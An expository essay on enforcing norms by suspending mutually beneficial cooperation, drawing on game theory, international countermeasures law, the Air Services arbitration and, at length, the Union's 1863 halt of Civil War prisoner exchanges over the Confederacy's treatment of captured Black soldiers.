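# Enforcing Norms by Suspending Mutually Beneficial Cooperation When Verification Is Weak

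## What it means to enforce a norm by suspending cooperation

In reciprocal suspension, one party to a conflict or rivalry enforces a norm on the other by stopping a practice that both sides value and promising to resume it once the other side keeps the norm. The main historical case is from the American Civil War, when the Union stopped prisoner exchanges over the Confederacy's treatment of captured Black soldiers.

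Suspending cooperation is a way to enforce a norm when violations are hard to verify, no outside authority can compel compliance, and the two sides also cooperate in a way both can observe. For example, an army may want the enemy to treat captured soldiers decently, but neither side can see into the other's camps, and news of the captives comes mostly from rumour, letters and the occasional escaped prisoner. No court can make the enemy comply. The two armies do, however, exchange captives, and each can count the men who return and notice at once if the exchange stops. A government is in much the same position when it shares scientific data with a rival but doubts that the rival is keeping an agreed limit on weapons or AI systems.

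The suspender is the party that stops cooperating, and the target is the party whose conduct the suspender wants to change. The valued practice is the cooperation that the suspender stops, such as exchanging prisoners or sharing data. A treatment norm is a rule on how a party must treat people in its power, such as captured soldiers.

### Four marks

Other kinds of pressure look similar from outside, so the definition needs some care. A stoppage counts as reciprocal suspension when it has four marks:

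1. The practice benefits both sides.
2. Stopping it breaks no duty to the people whom the stoppage affects.
3. The suspender states what it demands.
4. The suspender promises to resume the practice once the target complies.

Because the cooperation benefits both sides, the target loses something while it is suspended, and the suspender, which also loses something, has a reason to resume it. The suspender's reason matters because a target considering compliance will wonder what it would gain. The target's grounds for believing that cooperation will resume are called assurance.

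Suspending cooperation can break a duty to another government without breaking a duty to the people affected. Enemies sometimes sign a prisoner exchange cartel, a written agreement on how they will swap or release captives. Stopping the exchange may break that promise to the enemy government, but it does not in itself break a duty to the captives, because a captor may ordinarily hold them until the fighting ends. Starving them would break such a duty, because a captor must feed its prisoners whatever the enemy does.

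Together, the demand and the promise let the target choose whether to end the suspension by complying. An army that lets prisoner exchanges lapse because it would rather keep enemy soldiers off the battlefield also hurts the other side, but the other side can do nothing to end the stoppage. Real cases are hard to classify because those who suspend cooperation often want both to enforce a norm and to gain an advantage.

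### Why future cooperation restrains present conduct

The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Here, an army cooperates by treating enemy captives well. The numbers below are illustrative, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
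| **A defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two sides play once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 4. Repeated play can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose each side cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A side that defects now gains 2 in this round (6 instead of 4) and loses 3 in every later round (1 instead of 4). Whether it comes out ahead depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts relative to the present one. At a δ of 0.5, the later losses are worth 3 today and outweigh the gain. At 0.25, they are worth only 1, so the side defects. The break-even point for this table is 0.4. One can also read δ as the chance that the relationship continues, which is why an army that expects the war to end next month is hard to restrain this way.

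Governments seem to reason this way about prisoners. Posner writes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a short notice of Morrow's book on compliance with the laws of war, that states follow the rules mainly when enemy retaliation would be worse than the temporary gain from breaking them. A state may still break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, because it would gain even if the enemy broke the rule too. Threatening to break the same rule in return won't deter such a state, but threatening to withdraw something else it wants might.

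Reciprocal suspension is a threat of that other kind, and game theorists have studied its basic structure under the name of multigame contact. In *Multigame contact and cooperation*, Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) had people play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas side by side, one with a strong temptation to defect and one with a weak one. The table above shows why linking the two could help. If the payoff for betraying a cooperator rises from 6 to 7 in one game and falls from 6 to 5 in the other, and the games are played separately, cooperation can be sustained in the harder game only if δ is at least 0.5, and in the easier one only if it is at least 0.25. If a defection in either game brings defection in both, a δ of 0.4 is enough to sustain cooperation in both. The extra incentive to cooperate in the easier game (prisoner exchange, say) makes up for the shortfall in the harder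 one (how the camps are run).

Linking games can also reduce cooperation. At a δ of 0.3, players could sustain cooperation in the easy game alone, but not in the linked pair, because a player who expects to lose both games for one betrayal may as well betray in both. The laboratory results fit this fairly well. Players who faced the same partner in both games did link them, but average cooperation did not rise, because cooperation in both games and defection in both became more common. In a second experiment, players saw the result of the hard game before they played the easy one. In theory this should have strongly favoured linking, but again there was no overall gain. Students playing for small sums are very different from armies, but the results are a reason not to assume that linking a second game must help.

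The experiment also differs from the problem of hidden norms in that each player learned the other's move after every round. Montez and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Thomas and Willig in which players observe each other's moves imperfectly. There, one mistaken defection sets off punishment in every linked game, and when observation is very poor, the losses exceed the gains from linking.

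### How suspension differs from its neighbours

A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful harm that one side inflicts in response to an unlawful act, to make the other side stop. An army that shoots ten captives because the enemy shot ten of its own has carried out a reprisal. Even if it has a clear demand and promises to stop, it has broken its duty to the captives it shot.

Hostage-taking is uncomfortably close to suspension, since in both cases people are confined while governments bargain. But the hostage-taker has no right to hold them, or threatens to harm them, so it offers only to end its own wrong. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, had this danger in mind when it forbade states to retaliate by violating the personal inviolability of diplomats. It reasoned that embassy staff would otherwise become "resident hostages" for the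 conduct of their government. A prisoner of war, by contrast, is lawfully in captivity before any suspension begins.

The boundary with economic sanctions is blurred. In 1992 the UN Security Council ordered all states to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya over the bombing of two airliners, and promised to end them if Libya complied with its demands. It lifted them in 2003, after Libya had surrendered the suspects. Most of the states ordered to take part had no quarrel of their own with Libya, and Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, doubt that sanctions by the directly injured states alone would have achieved much. If two rivals had instead halted a trade that both needed, on the same terms, the measure would have been both a sanction and a reciprocal suspension.

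Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state end or suspend a treaty after the other party's material breach. Ending the treaty drops the promise to resume cooperation if the other party's conduct improves. If a government terminates an extradition treaty because its neighbour refuses to hand over criminal suspects, it frees itself from a bad bargain but has nothing left to offer in return for better conduct.

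Tit-for-tat in kind means responding to the breach of a rule by suspending the same rule. Under postal conventions since 1920, for example, a postal administration may cut off mail service with a country that does not respect the free transit of mail. This works because the practice the norm requires is the same one that countries value. It cannot work for norms about how people are treated. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that European states cannot respond to torture in a fellow member state by torturing their own citizens, which would be illegal and achieve nothing. They have to withdraw some other form of cooperation.

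### Outcasting

In their article, Hathaway and Shapiro, a lawyer and a philosopher of law at Yale, argue that law can also work by outcasting, which means denying those who disobey the benefits of social cooperation and membership. They are responding to the view that international law is not really law because no police force enforces it. In medieval Iceland, which had no police, the assembly declared a man an outlaw and left everyone else to refuse him the benefits of society. In the World Trade Organization, a state that wins its case may suspend trade concessions to the loser up to an approved amount. In a companion post, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), they insist that outcasting is much more than shaming or shunning.

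Reciprocal suspension is a bilateral practice related to outcasting, and Hathaway and Shapiro's classification of outcasting regimes helps to describe it. They sort regimes by whether the excluding states must act or may choose to, whether a tribunal has to rule first, whether states withhold the same kind of benefit that the offender denied them, whether the response must be proportional, and whether outsiders may join in. They call withholding a different kind of benefit a cross-countermeasure. Sometimes a treaty's designers must first create a benefit that can be withheld. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, gives its members the right to trade restricted chemicals with one another, which they can then deny to a member that breaks the protocol's limits.

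A typical wartime suspension is optional, involves only the two enemies, is not overseen by a tribunal, and withholds one kind of cooperation (exchange) in response to a violation of another kind (treatment). Hathaway and Shapiro found real examples of eight of thirty-two possible types of regime, and none of the eight has that combination. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of deciding how large a response should be when it differs in kind from the offence. They ask what the economic penalty for violating the laws of war should be, and conclude that in most cases only an authoritative body could settle it. They also say that their survey is far from exhaustive, and because it covers standing legal regimes, it would not include a bargain struck between enemies in the middle of a war. Still, wartime suspension lacks the safeguard of an authoritative body, on which most durable systems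 of exclusion rely.

Some of the limits they describe apply directly here. Outcasting cannot hurt a party that has already cut itself off, as they thought Burma largely had by 2011. It also favours the strong. After Antigua won a case against the United States over internet gambling, a WTO arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year. Antigua had not done so when they wrote, and it bought 58.2 percent of its imports from the United States. Finally, outcasting punishes violations but does not reveal them, so it depends on somebody noticing. They cite oil discharges at sea, which investigators have long struggled to trace to a particular ship.

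A party that suspends cooperation needs no force to withhold a benefit that depends entirely on its own actions. An army can stop handing over prisoners by continuing to hold them, whereas a port that forbids an unsafe tanker to sail may have to detain the ship.

### The law of countermeasures

International law has rules for a state that wants to withhold what it owes to make another state meet its obligations. The International Law Commission set them out in articles 49 to 54 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty. Tams (2002) records that the UN General Assembly took note of them that December, in resolution 56/83, and commended them to governments.

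A countermeasure is conduct that would normally breach an obligation to another state but that the law excuses because it responds to that state's own wrongful act. If the injured state does something unfriendly that it was always free to do, such as ending a voluntary aid programme, lawyers call it retorsion, and the articles do not apply. A state that suspends cooperation therefore needs to know whether it had promised to cooperate. It needs a legal excuse to stop exchanging prisoners under a signed cartel, but may not need one if the exchanges were only an informal habit.

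Article 49 allows countermeasures only to induce compliance, never as punishment. The injured state suspends performance of an obligation "for the time being" and should, as far as possible, choose measures that let it resume performance afterwards. Article 50 bars countermeasures that affect certain duties, including those protecting fundamental human rights and the humanitarian rules against reprisals. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury. Under article 52, the injured state must first call on the other state to comply, give notice of what it intends and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It must also halt the countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions. Article 53 requires it to end them as soon as the other state has complied. Article 54 leaves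 open what states other than the injured one may do.

Countermeasures closely match the four marks, including the stated demand and the return to normal. However, the commission uses the word countermeasure only for measures outside armed conflict and leaves wartime reprisals to other rules, so the articles serve only as an analogy for a suspension between armies. A state that retaliates also takes a risk, because if it has misjudged the facts and no breach occurred, it may itself be the wrongdoer. That risk is serious in the cases considered here, where the suspending party cannot easily verify what happened.

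The articles permit a state to respond to a breach on one subject by suspending an obligation on another. Hathaway and Shapiro class customary countermeasures as responses in kind, but the commission's commentary expressly says they need not be. Its final wording, reproduced in ILSA's *Countermeasures*, explains that reciprocal countermeasures are "inconceivable" for some obligations, such as those on human rights. Requiring responses in kind would also reward the worst offenders, since the injured state could not commit the same violations in return. However, the commission adds, citing an aviation dispute, that a response on the same or a closely related matter is more likely to be proportionate.

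### The Air Services arbitration

In 1978 the American airline Pan Am wanted to resume flights from the US West Coast to Paris by way of London, where passengers would change from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France refused, saying that its 1946 air agreement with the United States did not allow a change of aircraft in a third country. Pan Am flew anyway. On 3 May French police surrounded its plane at Orly airport and ordered the captain to fly back to London with everyone still on board, and Pan Am suspended the service.

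These facts come from the award in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978). On 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration. On 9 May its Civil Aeronautics Board ordered two French airlines to file their flight schedules. On 31 May it issued a second order, which would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris from 12 July for as long as France kept Pan Am's service out. On 11 July the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate. The ban never took effect, although the commission's later commentary describes it as if it had.

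This was a suspension in kind because both the offence and the response concerned air services under the same agreement. But France had objected to one way of running a route, while the United States was about to close another route altogether. France called the response unlawful, so the three arbitrators had to decide how much retaliation was too much. They accepted that a countermeasure must have some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach. In judging this, they considered both Pan Am's losses compared with those the French airlines would have suffered and the principle at stake, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries that could have followed France's example. They concluded that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate", though they admitted that neither side had given them enough evidence for more than a very rough judgement.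 They held unanimously that the United States had been entitled to act, and by two votes to one that Pan Am could change planes in London. Paul Reuter, who dissented on the change of planes, agreed with the legal test for countermeasures but recorded serious doubts about whether these ones had passed it.

Under the award, a countermeasure may harm the target more than the breach harmed the suspending party if an important principle is at stake. But the arbitrators warned that countermeasures invite further countermeasures, so they should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party" and should be accompanied by a genuine effort to settle the dispute.

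It is unclear from the dates whether the threat worked. France accepted the principle of arbitration on 13 May, after the order about schedules but well before the order that would have grounded Air France's Los Angeles flights. The approaching ban may have sped up agreement on the final terms, which let Pan Am make 95 flights in each direction while the case was pending, but the award does not establish whether it did. The dispute was easier than those over prisoners or weapons, because everybody could see what France had done at Orly and the two sides disagreed only about whether it was lawful.

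### A borderline case: North Korea in 1994

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities and helps countries build and run them. A state that signs a safeguards agreement promises not to turn nuclear material into weapons, opens its sites to inspectors and gains access to training, equipment and expert advice. On 10 June 1994 the agency's governing board suspended all technical assistance to North Korea. Hathaway and Shapiro cite this as an example of outcasting.

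In some ways this case is closer to the central problem than the Paris flights were, because a state can divert nuclear material secretly. The demand was written in the safeguards agreement, and withholding technical help broke no obvious duty to any individual North Korean. The board suspended the help rather than abolishing it, which at least implies that compliance would have restored it. But the benefit was not mutual, since assistance flowed only from the agency to North Korea. The access that the agency's inspectors received is better counted as part of the norm than as a return for the help, because such an agreement was supposed to secure that access anyway. Without mutual benefit, the target has less assurance that cooperation will resume. An army that has stopped exchanging prisoners wants its own men home and so gains by keeping its word, whereas a donor that has stopped giving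 saves money every month, and the target has little besides the donor's word to assure it that the help will return.

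## The American Civil War: stopping prisoner exchange over the treatment of Black soldiers

In the American Civil War (1861–65), the federal government (the Union) fought to bring back the slaveholding Southern states that had seceded and formed the Confederacy. The Union stopped exchanging prisoners in the summer of 1863 and later demanded equal treatment for captured Black soldiers as a condition of resuming. By the end of the war, the Confederacy had recognized freeborn Black soldiers as prisoners of war, but it still treated most of those who had escaped from slavery as recovered property. Historians disagree about why the Union stopped the exchanges and how much stopping them contributed to this partial result.

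### The privateers dispute and the Dix-Hill Cartel

The Union and the Confederacy threatened each other's prisoners before they had agreed on a way to exchange them. The first dispute was over privateers, privately owned ships that a government licenses to seize enemy vessels. President Abraham Lincoln's administration did not recognize the Confederacy as a government, so it treated their captured crews as pirates, whom a court could hang. According to an extract in the New York Correction History Society's *Portals to Hell*, the Union captured its first privateer crew, the twenty men of the schooner Savannah, in June 1861 and jailed them in New York.

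That autumn a court in Philadelphia sentenced the crew of another privateer, the Jeff Davis, to death. According to Pickenpaugh's *Prisoner Exchange and Parole*, the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, sent word that he had chosen an equal number of Union prisoners to die in the same way, and Lincoln backed down. Davis could easily monitor the case, because anyone could learn what a Philadelphia court had done with the men.

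For the first year of the war, exchanges were small and local. Two commanders in Missouri argued for so long over which prisoners should count that each got back only three men. Ulysses S. Grant sent three captives back to the Confederates but forbade his officer to discuss terms, because any agreement might imply that the Confederacy was a country. As reports of bad conditions in Southern prisons spread, Congress and the newspapers pressed for a better system. On 22 July 1862, Major Generals John Dix, for the Union, and Daniel Harvey Hill, for the Confederacy, reached the agreement known as the Dix-Hill Cartel.

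The cartel fixed how many enlisted men an officer of each rank was worth. After the two sides had swapped prisoners of equal value, the side with prisoners left over released them on parole. Parolees promised not to fight until their own side had released an enemy captive in exchange. An agent of exchange on each side kept the accounts. The cartel emptied the prisons quickly. Between July 1862 and March 1863, the number of captives fell from 7,850 to 332 at Camp Douglas in Chicago, and from 3,434 to 30 at Fort Delaware.

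It also caused quarrels that matter for later events. Confederate commanders often paroled men on the battlefield instead of delivering them to an agreed exchange point, and Union generals denied that the cartel allowed this. Many paroled soldiers thought they owed their own army nothing until they were exchanged. At one count, the Union's camp for parolees near St Louis had 818 men present and 971 absent.

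### The Confederate policy on Black soldiers

The cartel Dix and Hill negotiated did not mention colour. The Union mustered its first authorised Black regiment in November 1862, and nearly 200,000 Black soldiers eventually served. Confederate leaders regarded a slave in Union uniform as a rebel against his master, and his white officer as the man who had incited him. Confederate soldiers captured four Black men in Union uniform on an island off Georgia that month, and the Confederate secretary of war, James Seddon, ordered their summary execution, according to the historian Lorien Foote's *A Confederate Concession* in The Civil War Monitor. In December Davis instead told the army to hand slaves captured in arms, and the officers serving with them, to the state governments for trial.

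Within days the Union stopped exchanging officers. The *Chronology of the Prisoner of War Exchange and Parole Cartel*, which draws on the official records and several histories, dates the Union's decision to allow these exchanges again to March 1863. Davis had not withdrawn his proclamation, but William Ludlow, the Union's agent of exchange, later wrote that the two sides had ignored it after a little delay. Confederate officials may have concluded that such a stoppage would not last.

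On 1 May 1863 the Confederate Congress passed a harsher policy (House Divided, a Civil War archive at Dickinson College, reproduces the text). A military court could put to death any white officer who commanded Black troops. The army was to deliver "all negroes and mulattoes" captured in arms to the state where they were captured, to be treated under that state's laws. The resolution did not distinguish between free men and slaves. It did not mention exchange either, but the army could hardly exchange a soldier it had handed to a state.

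Few people on either side knew how the Confederacy would apply this policy. Westwood (1982), in *Captive Black Union Soldiers in Charleston*, found that in July 1863 neither P. G. T. Beauregard, the Confederate general commanding at Charleston, nor the governor of South Carolina knew that the resolution had passed. A congressman had told Beauregard that it had failed. The state's attorney general advised that South Carolina law presumed any Black person to be a slave until shown otherwise, which put free men from the North at risk too.

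### How the Union stopped the exchange

On 25 May 1863 Henry Halleck, the Union general-in-chief, ordered commanders to stop paroling or exchanging Confederate officers. On 13 July the secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, ordered that no more prisoners of any rank go to City Point, the exchange point in Virginia. Ludlow protested that this went too far, and the government replaced him with Sullivan Meredith, who took a harder line.

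When the Union stopped exchanges, it did not at first make its demand clear. The telegrams of 25 May and 13 July gave no reason. On 19 July William Hoffman, who ran the Union's prisons, told Ludlow that deliveries would resume after a "better understanding in relation to the cartel" and stricter Confederate observance of it. That could refer to the treatment of Black prisoners, to the quarrels over parole, or to both. Ludlow had already warned Robert Ould, his Confederate counterpart, that the Union would protect its soldiers "without regard to color", but the penalty he named was retaliation rather than a halt to exchanges. On 7 August Meredith told Stanton that he intended to insist on prisoner-of-war status for Black troops and their officers.

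The Confederates did not stop exchanging prisoners at the same time. On 21 July the Richmond Examiner's *Prisoners Sent Northward* reported that 1,006 Union prisoners had left for City Point under the cartel two days earlier. Local exchanges also continued. On 24 July truce boats met in Charleston harbour to return wounded white soldiers to the Union lines, while their Black comrades remained in the city.

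### What General Orders 252 threatened

On 30 July 1863 Lincoln signed *Order by the President*, which the War Department issued the next day as General Orders No. 252. The order declared that the laws of war allowed no distinction of colour among prisoners. It required the execution of a Confederate soldier for every Union soldier whom the enemy killed in violation of those laws. For every Union soldier whom the enemy enslaved, a Confederate prisoner would do hard labour until the enslaved man was freed and treated as a prisoner of war.

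Lincoln mentioned neither the cartel nor exchange in this order, and Stanton had stopped deliveries seventeen days earlier. Even so, the order is often credited with suspending the cartel. The National Park Service's *Prisoner Exchanges Halted*, for instance, quotes a statement that the order "effectively suspended" the agreement until the Confederates accepted equal treatment. Stanton had stopped cooperating, whereas Lincoln was threatening reprisals. Because the Union did both within three weeks, historians have great difficulty telling which changed Confederate behaviour.

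Lincoln's threat may also have made that behaviour harder to see. In *History of the Fifty-Fourth Regiment of Massachusetts Volunteer Infantry* (1894), Luis Emilio thought that the order had stopped the Confederates from enforcing their policy openly, and that they then decided to stop reporting the Black prisoners they held and to refuse to exchange them. Emilio was not a neutral witness, since he had been a captain in the 54th, a Black regiment recruited mainly in the North, but if he was right, the threat discouraged public executions and encouraged concealment.

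### How news of the captives reached Washington

The first real test came with the 54th Massachusetts. Confederate troops captured thirteen of its men on James Island, near Charleston, on 16 July 1863, and the general who reported the capture asked his superiors, "What shall I do with them?" Two days later the regiment led an assault on Fort Wagner, which guarded the harbour, and lost many more men.

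The Union did not know how many of the missing were alive. The regiment reported 100 men missing after the assault. Emilio, writing three decades later, could name only 29 of the regiment's men who were taken prisoner. He estimated that the Confederates had captured at least 73, relying on the memories of a surgeon and a chaplain who had been captives themselves. This mattered because, as Foote explains, the customs of war required a government to have official information about an offence before it retaliated.

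Stanton had better information about three Black sailors from New York, Orin Brown, William Johnson and William Wilson. Confederate forces had captured them with the rest of the crew of the gunboat Isaac Smith in January 1863, paroled the white men at once and put these three in the Charleston jail. On 8 June the War Department's *General Orders, No. 167*, obscured their captivity by listing "all the officers and men" of the Isaac Smith as duly exchanged. In July the three sailors got a letter to the American consul at Nassau in the Bahamas, and the secretary of the navy passed it to Stanton. On 8 August Stanton ordered the close confinement of three South Carolinian prisoners as hostages for the sailors' lives. By 13 August a clerk in the Confederate War Department had noted that the Union was holding South Carolinians for "free negroes".

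Another year passed before a comparable message about the soldiers got out. A Union officer whom the Confederates released from Charleston on 3 August 1864 brought a letter from 40 men of the 54th Massachusetts, with their names attached. The *New-York Tribune* published the letter a week later and asked Massachusetts journalists to spread the list. The soldiers wrote that they had heard nothing from family or friends since their capture.

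The first message depended on three prisoners finding someone to carry a letter to a neutral port, and the second on an officer's release. Neither came from an inspection or a regular report by the enemy. Returning prisoners could also tell the Union what was happening in the camps. The white soldiers whom the Confederates sent back from Charleston in July 1863, for example, reported neglected wounds and needless amputations. By stopping the general exchange, the Union reduced the number of prisoners who could return with such information.

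### What the Confederacy conceded

The Confederates' first concession was restraint in prosecuting captured Black soldiers. South Carolina's governor, Milledge Bonham, wanted to try the captives of the 54th, as the resolution of 1 May allowed. On 10 August 1863 he promised to delay trying those born free in the North. Seddon advised him not to try any of the captives, or at least to suspend any death sentence. In September Bonham brought four alleged former slaves before a local court, where their lawyers argued that a civil court could not try soldiers for acts of war. All five judges agreed that they had no jurisdiction.

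On 25 August, during talks on exchange, Ould told Meredith that the Confederates would "die in the last ditch" before they gave up the right to return recaptured slaves to slavery. Pickenpaugh cites this as evidence that they would not exchange Black troops. But according to Foote, Ould added that they were willing to make exceptions for free Black men. The Confederacy eventually settled on that distinction between free Black men and recaptured slaves.

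The Confederacy applied the distinction in practice before it said so officially. In March 1864, Black soldiers captured at the battle of Olustee in Florida began to arrive at Andersonville, the new military prison in Georgia. Its startled commander asked for instructions and was told to treat them as prisoners of war until further orders. Their treatment was still far from equal. Prison staff left their wounds untended and put them to manual labour, and guards sometimes whipped them. Of the 106 Black soldiers eventually held there, 33 (31 percent) died, close to the overall death rate of 29 percent.

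That spring the Union made its demand explicit. Grant had taken command of all its armies in March, and Confederate troops killed surrendering Black soldiers at Fort Pillow in Tennessee on 12 April. Five days later Grant instructed Benjamin Butler, the general negotiating with Ould, to accept "no distinction whatever" in the exchange of white and Black prisoners. If the Confederates did not agree, Grant would treat that as a refusal of all further exchange. Seddon wrote that he doubted whether his side would tolerate exchanging Black soldiers at all. The National Park Service presents this remark as his reply to Grant, but he wrote it two months after Grant's instruction, to Howell Cobb, a Confederate general in Georgia.

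Seddon changed his position that summer, after the *Tribune* published the prisoners' names. On 31 August 1864 he told Bonham that the 1863 resolution was no longer applied in practice. He cited the "embarrassments attending" free Black prisoners and the serious consequences that strict enforcement might bring. He instructed other governors to treat free Black men captured in uniform as prisoners of war, except in "trivial particulars indicative of inferior consideration".

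The Union learned of the change in October. On 9 October the Confederates released three lieutenants captured while commanding Black troops, and a few days later they delivered the three sailors from the Isaac Smith and two other Black sailors. Meanwhile Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander in Virginia, had proposed an exchange between his army and Grant's. On 3 October he explained that it would include Union soldiers "of whatever nation and color", but not deserters or "negroes belonging to our citizens". The offer covered free Black soldiers, but Grant refused it because it left out former slaves, saying that the government owed the rights of soldiers to everyone it had received into its armies.

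Four months later the Union accepted less than it had demanded. On 2 February 1865 Grant told Stanton that he was arranging to exchange about 3,000 prisoners a week. Six days later the Confederate Congress narrowed its resolution to threaten retaliation over the use of "negro slaves" in war instead of "negroes", and repealed the clauses on punishing white officers and handing Black prisoners to the states. On 23 February Confederate agents in Virginia delivered 14 Black soldiers for exchange. Between 22 February and 4 March the Confederates released 8,684 prisoners near Wilmington, North Carolina, including 120 Black soldiers. Nine of the thirteen men captured on James Island were still alive by then.

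Most former slaves got nothing from this. Foote reports figures from the historian Caroline Wood Newhall, who searched the service records of Black regiments and counted at least 2,323 Black captives from 48 regiments. The Confederate military enslaved about 1,900 of them. The Union recovered 201 through exchange, and its forces liberated 384. These groups can overlap, since Union troops might later free a man whom the Confederates had put to forced labour.

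The total is a minimum. Newhall has examined about 50,000 service records from 51 regiments, but the Confederates often recorded a Black prisoner only as somebody's slave. In an article for the Nau Center for Civil War History, she describes a list of thirty "slaves" held in a Richmond prison in November 1864. She compared the list with her database and identified at least eight of them as captured Union soldiers, which a Union official with the same list could not easily have done.

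### Why the Confederacy gave way

Foote credits Lincoln's retaliation order and the hostages who made it believable. The dates of August 1863 fit her account well. Stanton ordered the taking of hostages on the 8th, Bonham agreed to delay the trials of freeborn men on the 10th, and Ould offered his exception on the 25th. Beauregard sent an officer to remind Charleston's provost marshal that if anyone enslaved or executed the prisoners, the Confederate army would suffer the retaliation. According to Westwood, Beauregard had learned a month before the captures that the Union was holding several young Confederates from wealthy planter families, reportedly as hostages for Black troops and their officers.

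But Foote herself shows that the Confederate government had other reasons to hesitate. Two senior officials in its War Department, one a former US Supreme Court justice, believed that free Black men from the North were lawful soldiers. Others worried about foreign opinion. The judges in Charleston had refused to try even the alleged slaves. Bonham's promise also came before the clerk in Richmond noted the hostages in his diary, although he may have heard of them earlier.

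The hostage explanation has more difficulty accounting for the former slaves, who gained little from Lincoln's order even though it covered all Union soldiers equally. Foote answers that the administration backed its threat with hostages only for freeborn men, and so protected only them. That is plausible, but the Confederacy also had least to lose by yielding over freeborn men, because no Southern owner claimed them. Recognising an escaped slave as a soldier would have meant admitting that a slave could free himself by enlisting. The evidence cannot separate the effect of a stronger threat from that of an easier concession.

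The halted exchange is a weaker explanation for what happened in 1863. The halt was only six weeks old when Ould offered his exception, and it had not yet deprived the Confederacy of many soldiers. In July Grant had captured a garrison of about 30,000 men at Vicksburg, Mississippi, and paroled them instead of sending them to prison camps. On 7 September the Confederates announced that most of them had been exchanged. Having just recovered an army, the Confederacy had little need to make concessions to recover the rest of its men. If it had been trying to restart the exchange, one would also expect it to have publicized its change of policy after Ould's remark. Instead, it began treating free Black captives as prisoners of war at Andersonville in March 1864 and left the Union to find out in October.

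The halt was probably having more effect by the second half of 1864. Lee's proposal included free Black soldiers in an exchange he wanted, and the Confederates also offered general exchanges in August 1864 and January 1865. By then they badly needed soldiers. That need, which is often given as a separate explanation for the concession, would also have made the halt more harmful to them, so the two explanations largely support each other.

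The Confederacy was also short of labour, which gave it a reason to keep Black prisoners rather than exchange them. In an interview with The Oberlin Review, Caroline Wood Newhall says that towards the end of the war the Confederates deliberately took Black soldiers alive because they needed workers. Slave prices had risen with inflation. Owners in Virginia who had paid $1,000 to $2,000 for a man at the start of the war valued men at $4,000 to $6,000 each by the end of 1864. A captured former slave working on fortifications was worth more to the Confederacy than a free man it had no claim to, and exchanging him would have meant giving him up. The need for labour therefore helps to explain both why many captives survived and why the Confederacy would not exchange most of them.

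On this evidence, the threat of retaliation probably did most to protect the freeborn prisoners in 1863. The halt in exchanges probably helped to get free Black soldiers included a year later, but neither measure made the Confederacy recognise former slaves as soldiers.

### Grant's manpower argument

Many people have doubted that the Union stopped the exchange for the sake of Black soldiers. They usually cite a letter that Grant wrote to Butler on 18 August 1864. Grant argued that refusing to exchange prisoners was hard on the Union men in Southern prisons but humane to those still fighting, because every Confederate whom the Union released would return to the war, while those it held "amount to no more than dead men".

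The letter cannot explain why the exchange stopped, because Grant wrote it thirteen months after Stanton's order, and in 1863 he was still a commander in the West with little say. The Union stopped exchanging officers before its victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg in July 1863 gave it a large advantage in prisoners. Pickenpaugh finds no evidence in the documents that Washington had any motive beyond concern for its Black soldiers. In his annual report, Stanton said the exchange stopped because the Confederates refused to exchange Black soldiers, and the Confederates never tested his sincerity by offering to exchange them all.

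"Nothing" is too strong, however, because Union officials had other grievances and could see the military advantage. Two days after Stanton's order of July 1863, Hoffman estimated that the Union had 12,000 to 15,000 of its own men to recover and held nearly 50,000 Confederates. The dispute over paroles also grew. In April 1864 Grant demanded that the Confederates treat Black prisoners equally and compensate the Union for two garrisons, Vicksburg's and one other, that they had returned to service early. On 7 May the War Department claimed in its *Declaration of Exchange of Prisoners of War* that the Confederates still owed it 33,596 men. Newhall judges that Black soldiers were a major reason for the suspension but not the only one.

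Grant's position in August 1864 is also disputed. A separate National Park Service page on his letter to Butler argues that he still favoured exchanging equal numbers and objected only to the cartel's rule that the side with more prisoners must release the surplus. But the day after writing it, he told the secretary of state, William Seward, that the Union should not make "a single exchange" until the war ended. The same page blames Grant for failing to resume the cartel once the Confederacy had agreed to include Black prisoners, but the Confederacy had not clearly agreed to this. Ould accepted a man-for-man exchange on 10 August, and Butler had to ask on 27 August whether it covered Black troops. According to the *Chronology of the Prisoner of War Exchange and Parole Cartel*, no reply came, though Ould said after the war that it was Butler who had failed to answer.

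The Union's later conduct also leaves its motive unclear. In September it agreed to exchange sick and wounded prisoners, and General William Sherman exchanged about 2,000 men each way with the Confederate army facing him in Georgia. Emilio complained that the government had apparently waived every other question, and he found no record that any Black soldiers were released until months later. Yet in October Grant gave up a chance to recover white and free Black soldiers because Lee would not return former slaves. By February 1865, with the Confederacy close to defeat, Grant had resumed exchanges without getting it to agree to return former slaves.

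Most likely, equal treatment was a real reason for stopping the exchange in 1863, and by August 1864 the Union also had a military reason not to restart it. The military reason weakened the Union's bargaining position, because the Confederates could doubt that even full compliance would bring their men home.

### How many deaths the halt may have caused

More than 30,000 Union soldiers and more than 25,000 Confederates died in captivity, by Pickenpaugh's totals. Neal (2015), in *Surrendered*, counts more than 409,000 prisoners, excluding those paroled on the battlefield, so roughly one in seven died. Newhall has confirmed 273 deaths among the Black captives she identified and thinks the true number is probably 686, which would be about 30 percent of them and double the rate for white prisoners.

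Most of these deaths probably came after July 1863, because the cartel had nearly emptied many of the prisons before then. Andersonville opened seven months after the halt in exchanges, and about 8,000 prisoners had died there by late August 1864. A burial sergeant at Salisbury, North Carolina, recorded 3,406 deaths from October 1864 to January 1865. The eight largest Union prisons had 1,646 deaths in February 1865, their worst month, just as general exchanges resumed. These three counts alone come to about 13,000.

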